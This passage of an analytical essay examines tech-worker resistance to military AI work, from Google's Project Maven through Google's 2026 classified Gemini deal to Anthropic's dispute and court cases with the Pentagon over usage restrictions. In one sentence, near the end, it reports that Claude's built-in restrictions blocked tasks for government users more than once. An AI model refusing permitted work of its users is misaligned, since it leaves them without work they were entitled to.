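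The finished product confirms this. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user of Maven Smart System selects a target the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all in one program. Its developers counted six points in the decision process where a person used to act. Manson reported in 2023 and 2024 that computers were taking over at three of them, though a commander still made the final decision to strike. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "all this stuff will become automated."

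The academics were right about the direction but wrong to call it a short step. Eight years later, Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the Pentagon's experimental drones. On small drone boats, ocean spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship. The military has been more willing to reduce the human role in desk work, where a person can still catch mistakes, than to remove human control of weapons.

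An engineer who labeled trucks for Maven in 2018 was therefore several steps away from a killing, but the project's leaders had already planned those steps. The signers of the Maven letter saw this more clearly than Google's executives admitted. The distance hardly mattered to Nolan, who thought constant surveillance harmed people even if no missile followed. Boyle's talk of precision doesn't address that harm, since a more capable camera makes it worse.

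### What Google's refusal changed

If the employees hoped to keep AI out of drone warfare, they failed, because Maven continued after Google left. The Pentagon has since made Maven Smart System a permanent program with its own budget line. Google has also returned to military AI, with an agreement to supply AI for classified networks.

That failure also complicates Boyle's argument that refusal leads toward defeat. When one of the world's best AI companies refused, the Pentagon found replacements and had a system in use within a few years. The most serious claim that the refusal did harm comes from a member of the Maven team. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. The team member wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The military did not use Maven in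 that strike, so nobody can know whether it would have saved them. Better software might have alerted the crew to the children nearby. But the crew's first mistake was to take an aid worker for an attacker, and software that labels cars and people would not have corrected it.

Nolan never expected to stop the project by leaving. No individual can prevent a large corporation from doing what it wants, she said, "but I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it." Evidence that someone else did the work doesn't weaken that reason, which is about her own part in it. Boyle warns about what would happen if a whole generation of engineers refused. Google's withdrawal didn't test that, because Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon were willing to do the work.

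## Who should decide whether a company's AI serves the military

An individual engineer can refuse defense work by turning down an assignment or quitting, as Laura Nolan did after Maven. Employees can press their company to drop a contract, as the signers of the Maven letter did. Company leaders can sell to the military but impose a usage restriction, a contract term that forbids certain uses of the product. Boyle's warnings about losing a future war concern individual engineers, and her advice to founders concerns employees who organize. Neither deals with usage restrictions, which led to a court battle between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

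### Boyle's advice to founders

On the Shawn Ryan Show in July 2025, Boyle argued that a small "activist class" can damage a company whose leaders let it take control. She thinks founders should follow the example of Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who told dissenters to leave in 2020.

Part of Boyle's argument is sound. About one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven letter, and they had no mandate from the rest. A company that let petitions decide its contracts would be hard to run, and its customers couldn't rely on it.

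The claim about damage is weaker. Google gave up a contract that its own sales team estimated was worth about $15 million. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The protest may have cost Google other business in between, but it didn't shut the company out of defense work. The activists never controlled Google, either. Its executives gave way after weighing the consequences of upsetting them.

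### What Armstrong did at Coinbase

Armstrong acted after employees walked out over the company's stance on Black Lives Matter, according to *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy* (Roberts, 2020). He wrote in a blog post that Coinbase would focus on its mission and engage only "minimally" with outside causes, as *Coinbase offers exit package to employees upset by rules against political engagement* (Sagan, 2020) reported. Unhappy employees could leave with four to six months' severance. About 60 people, or 5 percent of the staff, accepted, according to *Coinbase says 60 employees are leaving over its apolitical stance* (Shen, 2020).

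The number of people who took Armstrong's offer is a poor measure of dissent, since some who disagreed probably stayed and some who left may have wanted the money. But it is almost the same share of staff as signed the Maven letter at Google. If Google had made the same offer in 2018 and every signer had accepted, it would have had to replace more than 4,000 people, compared with Armstrong's 60.

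Armstrong's rule also covered a different kind of disagreement from the one at Google. His employees wanted Coinbase to take a position on racial justice, which has little to do with trading cryptocurrency, while Google's employees objected to something Google was building. A closer parallel would be Coinbase engineers objecting to a plan to sell software to the police for tracing customers' payments. A ban on outside causes wouldn't cover them, because their complaint would be about the company's own work.

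Boyle could reply that the same principle applies to the product, so the founder says what the company makes and people who don't want to make it should leave. That works well at Anduril, where every applicant knows what the company sells, but less well at a company that starts selling to the military after its engineers have joined.

### The employees' reply

In April 2026, Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. They wrote that being close to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). The signers of the Maven letter had made much the same argument.

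On its own, this is a better argument for quitting than for a veto. An engineer who feels responsible for her work can stop doing it, but her objection doesn't entitle her to stop colleagues who see nothing wrong with theirs. In 2018 most Google engineers could avoid Maven by working on something else. Avoiding military work is much harder now that Google supplies the military with Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, because anyone who improves Gemini may be improving a military tool. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways." Such a researcher can avoid contributing only by leaving or by changing the company's policy.

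The employees also object to secrecy. Most had learned of Maven from coworkers. In 2026, the DeepMind researcher said many staff still hadn't heard of the classified deal because Google had never clearly told them about it. This is a problem for Boyle's advice, since employees can't decide whether to leave over a contract they don't know about.

The military does classified work on networks cut off from the public internet, so Google can't see what users ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. The signers concluded that rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Short of that high standard, Google could build limits into the model itself, which would work, if imperfectly, without a connection to the company. The Pentagon's own inspectors and congressional committees can also examine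 classified programs, but they look mainly for illegal or wasteful conduct, and much of what worries the signers may be legal.

### Google's classified contract

Google had loosened its own rules before the negotiations began, dropping its pledges on both weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership," The Next Web reports. This is close to Boyle's argument about China. By March 2026, Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified tasks such as summarizing meetings, and the two sides were discussing classified use.

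More than 580 employees had signed the letter when its organizers sent it to Pichai on April 27. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The DeepMind researcher later put the total at about 1,000, a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter. That was less than 1 percent of the staff at a company of more than 100,000 people, so Boyle's figure is right for this protest, though it is wrong for the one in 2018.

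Google signed the deal anyway. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks. The military may use Gemini for "any lawful purpose." The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google must also remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use the government wants, which means Google has given up the limits it could have built into the model.

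Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried for two months to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes taking the case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch and proposing a framework that Google never evaluated. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had signed the April letter, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Liguori had complained that management mainly told employees to trust its leaders to sign good contracts.

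Some of those who stayed are trying to organize. On November 12, two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, for a ballot that could bring union membership to about 1,000 DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. A union would make the staff harder to ignore, but it wouldn't give them a veto over contracts.

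Google's leaders did roughly what Boyle recommends. They made the decision, and some of the people who couldn't accept it left. This suggests that activists have only as much power as management gives them, which makes her "activist class" look less dangerous than she says. But the outcome doesn't show whether the employees were right about the contract. They had warned that Google would be unable to stop harmful uses, and the terms it then signed don't let it block any lawful use.

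### Why employees lost leverage

Pichai ran Google during both protests, so a change of chief executive can't explain why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026. The most systematic evidence on what changed comes from *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), a study of US newspaper reports about protests, leaks, lawsuits and resignations by workers at Google and Microsoft. It covers 153 such actions from the late 1980s to March 2025, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

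Abdalla argues that companies have learned to resist worker activism by retaliating more often and by signing contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation because of worker pressure. Such a clause would have made it harder for Google to leave a contract such as Maven, though Google could still have declined to renew it. The newspaper count is weaker evidence because it measures how often the press reported workers' actions, not how often those actions succeeded. Abdalla also acknowledges that editors may have chosen to cover fewer of them.

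Laura Nolan told Fortune that Google had learned from Maven too. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find one another. She also blamed layoffs across the industry. In April 2024 Pichai sent staff a memo on workplace activism that Fortune (2024) compared to Armstrong's policy at Coinbase. Google had therefore adopted something like Boyle's advice more than a year before she gave it on the podcast.

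Layoffs probably matter less to DeepMind's researchers, since rival labs would gladly hire many of them. For them, the larger change is that Google now has more to lose by refusing. The Maven contract was small, while The Next Web values the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars. A company that refuses may also face punishment. Google risked only lost business when it let Maven expire, but by April 2026 its executives had seen the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic.

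Pressure can still have some effect. OpenAI signed its own classified deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Employees protested, and at least one senior employee resigned. They had help from customers, who could leave much more easily and boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. But he didn't concede that staff should judge military operations. He told employees they might approve of one strike and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt.

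### Anthropic's usage restrictions

Anthropic had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, and relaxed some of its terms for national security customers. But Anthropic still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

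Boyle's theory about activists doesn't fit this dispute, because Anthropic's leadership set the limits. Emails released in court show Amodei, the chief executive, personally negotiating them with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary (Constantin, *Anthropic*, 2026). About 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, but they worked for its competitors and had no power over Amodei. Telling dissenters to leave would have changed nothing, because Amodei himself was refusing the Pentagon's terms.

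Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California called the blacklisting "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

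On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. The majority wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks," according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

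In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive. Until the court acts, the appeals ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in place.

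The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. In September its chief technology officer confirmed that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). As with Maven, other companies were willing to step in, so the military still got AI on the terms the Pentagon wanted despite Anthropic's refusal.

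### Ulevitch's criticism of Anthropic

Boyle does not appear to have commented publicly on the Anthropic dispute. David Ulevitch, her partner at Andreessen Horowitz, discussed it in a March 2026 interview reported in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (Hoffman, 2026). He said he couldn't imagine putting himself in Amodei's position. He didn't want to be the person the military calls to ask "can we hit the enter button on this command or not," and added that he didn't have "a God complex." He argued that voters elect leaders who make laws and answer to oversight, so the people who serve the country should have the best tools available. He expected some engineers to choose companies like Anthropic and others to choose companies like OpenAI.

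Anthropic had written two prohibitions into a contract in advance, rather than asking to approve each command. But someone has to interpret such prohibitions, and the appeals court noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Claude's built-in restrictions had also blocked tasks for government users more than once. Ulevitch is right that a commander shouldn't have to settle a supplier's contract terms in the middle of an operation. Clearer terms would reduce that problem, and so would a rule that the supplier can object only before an operation starts.

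His trust in the law is less convincing on surveillance. Government agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyze it, which legal experts told Beatrice Nolan amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. Congress could forbid this, but until it does, a contract for "any lawful use" allows much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Democratic governments also don't normally require companies to sell the military whatever it asks for. Ulevitch's firm also has a financial interest in the question. Marc Andreessen now sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps shape, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*.

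Ulevitch's position doesn't follow from Boyle's advice to founders. She wants founders to set a company's direction and let those who disagree leave. Amodei is a founder who set a direction the Pentagon disliked. Boyle could consistently say that founders should overrule their employees and the government should overrule founders. But she would need a separate argument for giving the government that power, because her complaint about activists is only about who should run the company.
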